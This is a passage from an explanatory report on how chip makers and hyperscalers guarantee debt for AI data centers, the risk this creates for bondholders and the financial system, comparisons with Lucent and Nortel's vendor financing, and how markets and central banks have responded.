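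Lloyd's condition is too strict, because a customer can default while use of AI is still growing. Judge points out that a data center can be busy without earning enough to repay its owner's debts, since revenue is uncertain and repayment dates are fixed. Railroads transformed the United States in the 19th century, but many who financed them lost their money in the Panic of 1873. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, more than its rumored yearly revenue. It could get into trouble even without a collapse in demand, if it grew more slowly than planned and investors wouldn't cover the difference.

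Judge cites an estimate by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia that the hyperscalers' AI spending in 2026, about $750 billion, must bring in about $1.5 trillion from customers over the life of the equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $300 billion a year for a single year's spending, or five times Anthropic's rumored revenue. The gap is smaller than this comparison implies because many other companies also sell AI services.

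The repayment schedule is a better answer to CreditSights than any forecast of demand. Anthropic's rent should repay Big Sky in about five years, so a default in 2030 would cost Broadcom much less than one in 2028. Jeffrey Gundlach, the head of DoubleLine, compared long-term loans against AI chips to 30-year bonds backed by bananas, as Zhang reports in *“新债王”Gundlach警告*. The comparison is unfair to Big Sky, because its lenders should have their money back while the chips still have some use. It better fits a loan Schmedders found at CoreWeave, which runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it.

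But repayment reduces total exposure only if the guarantor stops giving new guarantees. Suppose Broadcom guaranteed a new $30 billion deal every year, and customers repaid each one evenly over five years. Its total exposure just after each signing would be $30 billion, then $54 billion, $72 billion, $84 billion and $90 billion, where it would level off. Although each guarantee would shrink on schedule, Broadcom would enter a slump with three times the exposure of a single deal. Nvidia's 25 percent limit would not prevent a similar buildup, because it applies to each deal and does not restrict the number of deals.

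A guarantor can also limit its loss by finding another user for the chips. CoreWeave rented out its older chips again at almost the original price, but computing power was scarce at the time. That is good evidence of what would happen if one customer failed in a healthy market, but creditors can learn very little from it about a slump in which several customers have too many chips.

### Many deals, few customers

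Schmedders argues that investors own many shares, bonds and private loans that seem separate but depend on the same few technology companies. His examples are Meta and Microsoft, which supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. The guarantees are also heavily concentrated, but mostly on OpenAI and Anthropic. The table breaks down the roughly $286 billion of known guarantees in November 2026 by the company whose default or departure could lead to a claim.

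| Company | Maximum guarantees | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $105 billion from Nvidia | 37% |
| Anthropic | about $72.5 billion from Broadcom | 25% |
| Meta | $41 billion from Meta itself | 14% |
| Others | about $68 billion | 24% |

OpenAI and Anthropic account for at least 62 percent of the total. Anthropic's true share is higher because the last row includes Google's support for data centers that will house Anthropic's chips.

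Concentration doesn't raise the average loss, but it makes a very large loss more likely. Suppose two guarantees each have a 10 percent chance of costing $10 billion. Their total expected cost is $2 billion, whether or not they are connected. But the chance of losing $20 billion is 1 percent if they are independent and 10 percent if the same event triggers both.

Investors could lose money without any default. If one of the big customers cut its spending plans, Schmedders writes, several investments could fall in value at once, and lenders might refuse to finance new projects or renew existing loans. Mariya Entina writes in a paper for DoubleLine that AI spending now supports the earnings of utilities, manufacturers and infrastructure suppliers, so a slowdown would hurt many investment-grade companies that few people think of as AI investments. An insurer that owns Big Sky notes, ordinary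 Broadcom bonds and a power company's bonds could find that all three depend on the same data centers.

The best argument against the worry is that no single guarantor carries all of this risk. Broadcom depends mainly on Anthropic, Nvidia's largest guarantee depends on OpenAI, and Meta's guarantees depend on its own need for data center space. Anthropic and OpenAI are also rivals. If one failed because its customers moved to the other, the surviving company would need more computing power and might take over some of the failed company's leases.

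That should reassure someone who holds only one guarantor's bonds. It is less help to a large fund that holds every guarantor's bonds. It would also help less if investors lost patience with AI developers in general, since both companies have relied on outside money. Schmedders also describes Nvidia's promise to buy, until 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. That makes CoreWeave's lenders safer, but Nvidia would have to pay for the capacity at about the same time as it faced claims on its guarantees.

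### What holders of ordinary bonds stand to lose

Brian Gelfand of TCW thinks these deals carry an elevated tail risk, meaning the chance of a rare but very large loss, because the promises are off the balance sheet. The accounting itself doesn't change that chance, but it makes it easier for investors to overlook the risk and accept too little interest.

The harm to ordinary bondholders would be greatest in a bankruptcy. Suppose a bankrupt guarantor has $80 of assets and $100 of bonds. Bondholders recover 80 cents on the dollar. If lenders also have a $40 guarantee claim that ranks equally with the bonds, the $80 has to cover $140, and everyone recovers about 57 cents. Broadcom could face a similar ratio of guarantee claims to debt. In a severe slump, it could owe about $27 billion on its two deals, equal to 45 percent of its reported debt.

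Companies rated as highly as Broadcom and Meta are very unlikely to go bankrupt. Their bonds are much more likely to fall in price. If investors began to demand 5.5 percent on a ten-year bond that pays 5 percent, its price would drop by just under 4 percent. Anyone who bought before the company gave the guarantee received no extra interest for this risk, whereas later buyers could read about the guarantee and ask for more.

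Bondholders also gain less than shareholders if the guarantees work out. Allianz Trade's *The (A)Iceberg Beneath* (2026) argues that shareholders get the benefit if the AI boom succeeds and creditors bear much of the loss if it fails. The long-term debt of the eight dominant American technology companies rose by 86 percent in the year to mid-2026, and their off-balance-sheet commitments make the imbalance worse. But the profit Broadcom makes on chips it sells with a guarantee does make it better able to repay its bonds, as long as it doesn't pay the money out to shareholders first.

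Those who are less worried usually point to the hyperscalers' cash flow. Brill (2026), who manages investment-grade bonds at the asset manager Invesco, reports in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* that the hyperscalers have added $365 billion of debt and $323 billion of yearly EBITDA since the end of 2024. That is only about $1.13 of new debt for each extra dollar of yearly earnings. Their EBITDA is forecast to grow 30 percent a year from 2026 to 2029, which would more than double it.

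These figures leave out the money that hyperscalers raise off the balance sheet, and EBITDA doesn't deduct the cost of building data centers. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, which does deduct that cost, to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. Long reports in *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级* that Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time since the company listed more than 20 years earlier. Broadcom and Nvidia have plenty of cash now, but much of it comes from the same hyperscalers' spending. A slump in that spending would therefore leave them with less cash just when bondholders needed it.

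Lloyd also argues that the companies are trying to finance their contingent liabilities, not hide them. Broadcom's ordinary bondholders have some protection against a surprise, because S&P has said it will include the company's support in adjusted debt. S&P added nothing to Meta's adjusted debt for the Louisiana guarantee, so buyers of Meta's bonds have to make that adjustment themselves.

A guarantor can also weaken for reasons unrelated to chips or data centers. On 25 November 2026, S&P warned that it would very probably lower Nvidia's AA rating after Jensen Huang resigned and then returned as chief executive (trend, 2026, *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung*). S&P was concerned about the company's governance, including whether board members had compromised their independence (Morales, 2026, *Credit rating agency puts Nvidia on notice for possible downgrade*). It expected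 to lower the rating by only one step unless investigations or new revelations did further damage. One step would hardly affect Nvidia's ability to pay, but lenders in Ohio are relying on that ability into the 2040s, and the company's position could change considerably by then.

### Does a guarantee create its own demand?

A chip maker that guarantees its customers' debts may mistake easy credit for demand. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* argues that lenders would not need Nvidia's involvement if the projects had proven cash flows and durable collateral. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026) reports that UBS analysts raised the issue of circular financing, in which suppliers help pay for purchases of their own products. The investor Jim Chanos mocked Nvidia for having to guarantee two-thirds of the cost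 of the chips it sold. He was reacting to reports of talks in July, but the guarantee Nvidia later signed covers data centers and power instead of chips.

Jay Goldberg of the brokerage Seaport Global compares Nvidia's backing to parents co-signing a mortgage, according to Fortune (2025). Start-ups that financed data centers often paid interest of up to 15 percent, while a company like Microsoft might pay 6 to 9 percent. A start-up that can pay $3 billion a year for five years could repay a loan of about $10.1 billion at 15 percent, $11.7 billion at 9 percent, or $12.6 billion at 6 percent. Even if a guarantee brought its rate down to Microsoft's, cheaper credit alone would let the start-up buy only 16 to 26 percent more chips.

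The effect in Big Sky looks smaller. If Anthropic could have borrowed everything at 8.5 percent, the rate on the unguaranteed notes, the drop to 5.75 percent would let it buy about 8 percent more chips for the same rent. That would help Broadcom's sales, but most of the demand would have existed without the guarantee. If lenders would have refused to provide $30 billion at any reasonable rate, most of the order depended on the guarantee, although Anthropic might still have used the chips profitably.

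Guarantees may also shift demand between suppliers without increasing it. CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, told Axios that Nvidia wants customers to choose its chips over competitors' and sees its support as another advantage. Broadcom followed Nvidia partly for the same reason. If each only wins customers from the other, total demand stays the same and both take on more risk.

Higher interest rates normally lead companies to borrow less. Bryan Whalen, who runs TCW's bond investments, thinks this no longer happens in AI, where companies keep borrowing even when bond investors charge them more, according to ION Analytics' *TCW’s CIO of fixed income says feedback loop on AI spending is broken*. A guarantee further weakens the restraint by lowering the rate for the customers that lenders trust least.

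### What happened to Lucent and Nortel

Telecom-equipment makers did something similar in the late 1990s. New phone and internet companies wanted to build networks but couldn't easily borrow, so their suppliers lent them money or guaranteed their loans. By the end of 2000, nine suppliers had extended about $25.6 billion, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by Webull.

Lucent, once part of the phone company AT&T, was the most aggressive lender, according to Tech Monitor. *Lucent Technologies Research Report* (Redfield, 2001) quotes an annual filing showing that by September 2000, Lucent had agreed to lend customers up to $6.7 billion and guarantee up to $1.4 billion of their debts. Its guarantees had more than tripled from $420 million a year earlier. Treasury & Risk (2002) describes a sales team that ignored warnings about customers' finances and used Lucent-backed loans to keep revenue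 growing at the rate Wall Street liked.

Then customers ran out of money and the established phone companies cut their spending. Lucent's *Annual Report 2002* (2002) shows how the damage spread:

| Fiscal year | Change in revenue | Provisions for bad debts and customer financing | Loss from continuing operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −26% | $2.2 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 2002 | −42% | $1.3 billion | $11.8 billion |

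By September 2001, Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion against the $3.0 billion its customers had drawn, so it expected to lose about 70 percent of the money. Lucent also had to borrow while it was financially weak. The Los Angeles Times' *Lucent Secures $6.5 Billion in New Financing* reports that the company was planning about 10,000 layoffs at the time, and that analysts thought the loan might save it from a junk rating.

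Nortel, a Canadian rival, had promised customers $4.1 billion in financing at the end of 2000 and cut this to $2.8 billion within three months, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. It had extended $150 million of credit to NETtel, a start-up that went bankrupt in October 2000. Two months later, the highest bid for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million, about 14 percent of Nortel's credit.

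But bad loans were a fairly small part of Lucent's collapse. Its provisions over two years came to $3.5 billion, about 13 percent of its $26 billion in losses. Revenue fell 57 percent over the same period, which left Lucent with unsold inventory, idle factories and businesses worth much less than it had paid for them. If AI followed the same pattern, lost chip sales would hurt Broadcom and Nvidia more than claims on their guarantees. Easy credit would still be partly to blame, because some of those sales would never have happened without it.

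### Where the comparison fails

Broadcom and Nvidia have promised more relative to their revenue than Lucent did. But before the crash, Lucent was already spending more cash than it earned.

| | Lucent, September 2000 | Broadcom, late 2026 | Nvidia, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for customers' financing | $8.1 billion, mostly loans | $72.5 billion of guarantees | $118 billion of guarantees |
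| Share of a year's revenue | 24% | about 61% | about 55% |
| Cash flow | −$2.1 billion in a year | $13.7 billion in a quarter | $74.4 billion in half a year |

Tunguz, a venture capital investor, calculated the share for Lucent. Broadcom's share is based on four times its latest quarterly revenue. Nvidia's is based on its $216 billion of revenue in the year to January 2026, so it would be lower at Nvidia's current level of sales. Nvidia's cash flow is measured before investment, unlike the other two companies'.

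The cash gives today's guarantors much more time to recover if a customer fails to pay. Their customers are also larger than Lucent's start-ups, few of which had revenue close to Anthropic's. But Nvidia depends more on its biggest customers than Lucent did. Tunguz found that Nvidia's two largest customers provided 39 percent of its revenue in 2025, compared with 23 percent for Lucent's two largest, AT&T and Verizon.

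Janus Henderson makes two further objections to the comparison. The first is that telecom companies built networks in the hope that users would come, while businesses and governments are already adopting AI quickly. This difference is real, but Judge notes that AI chips may be nearly useless after three to five years, whereas fiber-optic cable could sit unused for years until customers came. The second objection is that chip makers now buy shares in their customers, so they profit only if those customers succeed. That may be true of Nvidia's investments, but it doesn't apply to guarantees. Broadcom earns its profit when it sells the chips and can lose money on the guarantee years later, much as Lucent did with its loans.

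Outside lenders now provide the money, so more people should be checking each deal. Huang stressed that the six firms in Nvidia's program would each do their own research, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market*. But a lender with a full guarantee has less reason to examine the customer carefully. The most useful check comes from junior lenders, who have no guarantee and take the first losses. Junior lenders and owners put up about twice as large a share of the money in Broadcom's second deal as in Big Sky, so that check has become stronger.

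The SEC (2005), the American securities regulator, alleged fraud in Lucent's sales in 2000, saying that employees had falsified documents and hidden side agreements with customers. Nobody has accused Meta or Broadcom of hiding their guarantees in this way. But Lucent did disclose its main loan and guarantee totals, and that didn't prevent mistakes. Redfield, an accountant, read those totals in January 2001, thought that at first glance "things look okay here", and rated the shares a strong long-term buy.

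### Why investors still buy the debt

Most of these arguments give investors reasons to buy the guaranteed debt. Pinsent Masons expects insurers, pension funds and credit funds to buy debt backed by Nvidia's chips. Big Sky's A2 notes pay more than Broadcom's ordinary bonds, so investors who already trust Broadcom may reasonably prefer the notes if they can wait for their money after a default.

Brill writes that credit investors also increasingly want faster repayment, completed buildings, stronger leases and more collateral. Each of these reduces what a guarantor might have to pay, which also helps holders of the guarantor's ordinary bonds. Brill thinks yields on AI debt could be a "generational opportunity" but is keeping money in reserve, partly because he expects the debt to get cheaper. He thinks the main risk is that companies build more than customers need, even if the hyperscalers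 can meet their obligations.

Some buyers plan to sell their debt before it is repaid. Pimco, which also bought debt in Meta's Louisiana campus, bought $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data center in April 2026. By late October it had sold about half of each holding at a profit, according to Schmedders, and bond prices then fell. The investors who bought the Meta bonds from Pimco may now bear the risk that Meta won't want the campus in 2033.

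## Who holds the risk, and how have markets and central banks responded?

Bond funds, insurers and banks hold most of the debt that Meta and Broadcom have guaranteed. Prices of AI debt fell in the autumn of 2026, but heavy borrowing and rising interest rates seem to explain more of the fall than the guarantees do. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned that outsiders can't easily see who would bear the losses, and the Fed has responded mainly by gathering more information.

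### Who bought the guaranteed debt

| Deal | Debt behind the guarantee | Known buyers or lenders |
|---|---|---|
| Beignet (Meta, Louisiana) | about $27 billion | Pimco funds (about $18 billion at first), BlackRock, Apollo |
| Sopaipilla (Meta, El Paso) | $12.5 billion | A range of bond investors |
| Big Sky (Broadcom, for Anthropic) | about $30 billion | Banks, the insurer Athene and other investors |
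| October deal (Broadcom, for Anthropic) | about $43.5 billion | Financing led by three banks and Blackstone |

Pimco has already passed much of its risk to other investors. Citing Bloomberg, Yang Chen reports in Wallstreetcn's *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收* that Pimco paid clearly less than the official issue price for its Beignet bonds. It sold about $3 billion of them within six to eight months, while they traded above face value. The price initially rose above 110 cents on the dollar. If Beignet repays its debt in equal installments from 2029, that price means a yield of about 5.6 percent, a full percentage point below the rate at issue. Buyers at that price were evidently not very worried about Meta leaving.

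Pimco bought none of Broadcom's debt for Anthropic. It also turned down junk bonds from SoftBank and a loan for an Oracle-linked data center in New Mexico. It did take $4 billion of a SpaceX financing that supports AI work, so it was still willing to hold some AI debt. Yang doesn't report why Pimco stayed out of the Broadcom deal, but the price may have been too high.

The Federal Reserve's November report found that high-yield bond funds (which buy debt rated below investment grade), life insurers, business development companies and other private lenders held the riskier layers of data center debt, according to Lichtenberg. Atlas and the holders of the unguaranteed B notes would lose money first in Big Sky if Anthropic defaulted. Broadcom's shareholders would lose next, because any payment under its guarantee would reduce the company's profits. Holders of the guaranteed notes would lose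 money only if Broadcom could not pay.

Some holders of the riskier layers are already under strain, including business development companies, which are funds that lend to smaller businesses, often with individual savers' money. Fan reports that their prices had recently fallen, funds were limiting withdrawals, and investors were taking out more money than they put in. The Fed found that leverage at the largest life insurers remained historically high. For example, an insurer with $8 of its own capital for every $100 of assets loses half that capital if its assets fall by 4 percent.

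### What the banks' $1 trillion contains

The Fed found that the largest American banks have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to companies involved in AI financing. That includes exposure to large technology firms, data center developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The total can therefore include both a loan to a power company and a loan to a vehicle that owns only chips.

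Guaranteed debt is a small part of the big banks' exposure. The four deals in the table total about $113 billion, which would be 11 percent of that exposure even if the banks held all of it. They hold much less, because Pimco, Athene and others bought large shares.

The Chicago Fed points out that banks are also exposed indirectly, because they lend to private credit funds that finance data centers. Suppose a fund holds $100 of AI loans, funded by $60 from investors and $40 from a bank. If the loans lose $25 in value, the investors bear the whole loss and the bank can still get its money back. But the bank might well stop lending to the fund, and the fund's borrowers would then have to find money elsewhere.

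So far, borrowers in industries close to AI have fallen behind on bank loans about as often as other borrowers. The Chicago Fed still sees "notable tail risk", because chip makers, energy companies and data centers could all find it harder to repay their banks if software companies cut infrastructure spending.

The Fed still judged the banking system sound, and Fan reports that banks' capital was close to a historic high. The Fed's annual stress test checks large banks' exposures but does not cover life insurers or private credit funds.

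### How to read a data center bond's yield

Several risks affect the yield on a data center bond, and only some of them concern guarantees. It helps to split the yield like this:

yield = Treasury yield + extra yield on the tenant's ordinary bonds + extra yield for the project

The split for Beignet was roughly as follows. The last two rows are approximate because the project figure comes from City AM's estimate of Meta's extra financing costs.

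| Part of the yield | Beignet at issue | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury yield | about 4.35% | Interest rates in general |
| Extra on Meta's ordinary bonds | about 1.25% | Meta's own finances |
| Extra for the project | about 1% | The lease, the guarantee, the campus and the difficulty of selling the bonds |
| Total | about 6.6% | |

Treasury yields rose markedly between the Fed's spring and November reports, which raised the cost of all new borrowing. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, partly blames the hyperscalers, saying that "the competition for capital is real" (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI's hyperscalers are part of why your borrowing costs are rising*).

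Pimco strategist Lotfi Karoui disagrees. In a September report, summarized in TMTPost's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应*, he found little evidence that unexpectedly large AI bond sales were pushing up Treasury yields. He accepts that the investment boom as a whole may raise interest rates by increasing the demand for savings. The guarantees would not cause either effect.

The extra yield on a project's bonds over its tenant's own bonds is the best measure of how lenders see these structures. By late September 2026, investment-grade bonds backed by data centers that hyperscalers rent yielded nearly 1.8 percentage points more than the tenants' comparable bonds. By 10 November the gap had narrowed to about 1.46 points, according to Pimco figures in JRJ's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). Both figures are well above Beignet's gap of about 1 point when it was issued, though they cover a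 group of bonds with different tenants and contracts. At November's gap, a new $27 billion deal would cost about $120 million a year more than at Beignet's original gap.

Lenders therefore became warier of data center bonds. But Karoui expects the gap to narrow further, because permit restrictions and rising costs are delaying construction and leaving developers with fewer new bonds to sell. If supply affects the gap in this way, an increase in bond sales can widen it even when investors' view of the guarantees hasn't changed.

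A construction slowdown would support the price of existing bonds, which would benefit Pimco, still one of the largest holders of Beignet's debt. But it could also reduce sales at Broadcom and Nvidia, whose earnings back their guarantees.

### How far prices fell

Yang gives these prices, in cents per dollar of debt, for late October:

| Debt | Earlier price | Late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beignet | Above 110 soon after issue | Lower, with a further recent fall |
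| Oracle's data center campus in Michigan | 98.7 at issue | about 88 |
| Broadcom-linked debt | 98 to 100 at issue | about 96 |

The Michigan bonds fell by about 11 percent. S&P had cut the rating of Oracle, the tenant there, to the lowest investment grade in July, so investors had reasons to sell that were unrelated to Meta's or Broadcom's guarantees.

Changes in interest rates also move the prices of long bonds more. On the repayment schedule assumed above, a half-point rise in market rates would reduce the price of a bond like Beignet's by about 5 percent, even if investors' view of Meta's credit stayed the same. The same rise would reduce the price of Big Sky's five-year notes by only about 1.4 percent.

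The smaller fall in the Broadcom-linked debt is therefore more interesting, but Yang doesn't specify which notes were priced at 96. If they were the guaranteed A2 notes, their yield had risen from 5.75 percent to about 7.3 percent. Higher Treasury yields are unlikely to explain a rise that large in a few months. Investors would then have been demanding a noticeably higher return for relying on Anthropic, used chips and Broadcom's guarantee, or because of the prospect of another $63 billion of similar debt. If they were the unguaranteed B notes, they yielded about 10 percent, and the fall is little evidence of how investors viewed the guarantee.

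Investors had become more careful about AI debt, but not about corporate debt in general. The Fed found that the extra yield companies paid over Treasuries was below its long-run median, and Fan reports that it had hardly changed for investment-grade bonds.

### What default insurance shows

A credit default swap is insurance against a company's default. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the buyer's loss if the company defaults. If lenders would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, a premium of 1 percent a year corresponds to about a 1.7 percent chance of default each year (1 divided by 0.6). The real chance is usually lower, because sellers charge extra for uncertainty and banks can drive up the premium when they buy swaps to insure large loans.

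Oracle's premium had already hit a record in July. On 21 October, Yang reported new records for Oracle, Meta and SpaceX in a Wallstreetcn headline. A record premium indicates that risk has risen but not how large it is, since a strong company's premium can be small even at a record high.

The timing suggests that spending worried investors more than guarantees did. Yang connects Meta's record with Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that the company would bet even more on AI, while Meta's guarantees had been the same size since July. Oracle's guarantees were only $3.3 billion in June, compared with $260 billion of leases that had not yet started. Default insurance for these two companies therefore mostly reflects borrowing, leases and investment plans. The guarantees may still have made buyers of insurance slightly more nervous, but their effect is too small to distinguish.

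### Whether investors kept buying

By September, investors in highly rated company bonds were cautious about AI-related companies but were bidding strongly for the bonds of banks and industrial firms, according to Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026).

The volume of AI debt alone is reason for caution. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, Lichtenberg reports, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. AI debt rose from less than 6 percent of investment-grade bond sales by nonfinancial companies to about 31 percent in 2026. Many funds limit how much they hold in one industry, so they have to be selective about AI bonds even if they expect every one to be repaid.

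Pimco found direct evidence that surprise borrowing hurts existing bondholders. In six cases over the previous year, a company's existing bonds fell by an unusual amount around the time it announced an unexpected bond sale, according to TMTPost. Those cases involved ordinary debt, not guarantees. A similar drop in Broadcom's or Meta's bonds on the day of a new guarantee would be the clearest sign that bondholders treat guarantees as debt.

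Investors were still willing to lend to Meta in November, but at interest rates of 4.3 to 6.4 percent. *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065* (Rijo, 2026) describes the company's first euro bond sale, which attracted a record €53 billion of orders. That is almost six times what Meta sold, though investors often order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it. Interest on the bonds averages 5.3 percent, or about €479 million a year.

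Those investors were lending to Meta as a whole, three months after Bloomberg had drawn attention to its guarantees. They charged Meta more than Alphabet, and *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026) links the difference to a deeper worry about how companies pay for AI. The guarantees don't explain the difference well, because Alphabet had promised about $51 billion to support other companies, more than Meta's $41 billion. Alphabet's promises are less of a burden because it is a larger company. But Meta also had a negative outlook from S&P and two huge legal bills, and either could easily have raised its borrowing costs.

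### What central banks said

The Fed's November 2026 Financial Stability Report was the first to devote a section to borrowing for data centers. It also includes a survey in which the New York Fed asked contacts at banks, brokers, investment funds and advisory firms about possible shocks over the next 12 to 18 months. The samples were small, but about 20 of 23 respondents (87 percent) named AI as a major risk to the financial system in the autumn, up from 10 of 20 (50 percent) in the spring.

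The 87 percent figure is weak evidence that respondents feared guarantees. They mentioned complex financing, but Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) also lists cyberattacks and a slowdown in AI earnings among their concerns. Fifty-two percent gave the next most common answer, a broad fall in the price of risky assets. The survey took place in September and October, when AI shares were starting to fall sharply, and the 87 percent might have been lower under different market conditions.

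Fed Governor Michael Barr addressed the financing more directly in a speech in Milan on 16 November, warning that opaque arrangements can make a sell-off worse because it is "hard to know where risk resides". If an AI developer defaulted, investors might know that Broadcom guaranteed its debt, but not which insurers and funds own the notes or have lent to someone who does. They might then sell the shares and bonds of every company that could be involved, including those with no exposure.

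The autumn prices only partly fit Barr's warning. AI bonds with different tenants fell at about the same time, which is consistent with it. But Oracle's Michigan bonds fell much further than the Broadcom-linked debt, so investors were still distinguishing between the deals. No large AI developer had defaulted, and only such a default would properly test the warning.

The European Central Bank (ECB) also warned, in its November *Financial Stability Review* (2026), that circular financing makes it hard to gauge the underlying demand for AI. It found that AI companies' need for outside money increasingly links investors' exposures in different markets. The ECB separately examined the implications of AI borrowing for financial stability and the growing role of big technology companies in the euro bond market, where Meta had just borrowed.

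### What the authorities have done

The Fed has mostly tried to measure the risk. Warsh said in November that its staff had begun to model scenarios ranging from an AI-driven growth boom to a disappointment. In October, *Introducing Private Credit into the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Stefanescu, 2026) presented an addition to the Fed's regular statistics on who owns and owes what in the American economy. Yang cites an estimate that the private credit market exceeds $1.8 trillion, and much of the debt for AI chips comes from it. Better totals would help the Fed see how fast such lending is growing, though they would not necessarily show which insurer holds which notes.

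The accounts of the Fed's report by Lichtenberg, Fan and EconoTimes mention no new disclosure, capital or accounting rule. The ECB does argue for a "macroprudential lens" on investment funds and other nonbank lenders, meaning rules that consider the whole financial system as well as each firm. Its proposal is aimed at keeping markets working under stress, not at guarantees.

The Fed could not make most of the relevant changes itself, but other bodies could make them without it. The Financial Accounting Standards Board decides when Meta must record a liability, the SEC decides what companies must disclose to investors, and the states set capital requirements for American insurers. Disclosure would be the simplest place to start. A table of the maximum payment under each guarantee in each year would show bondholders how quickly Meta's and Broadcom's obligations are due to shrink.
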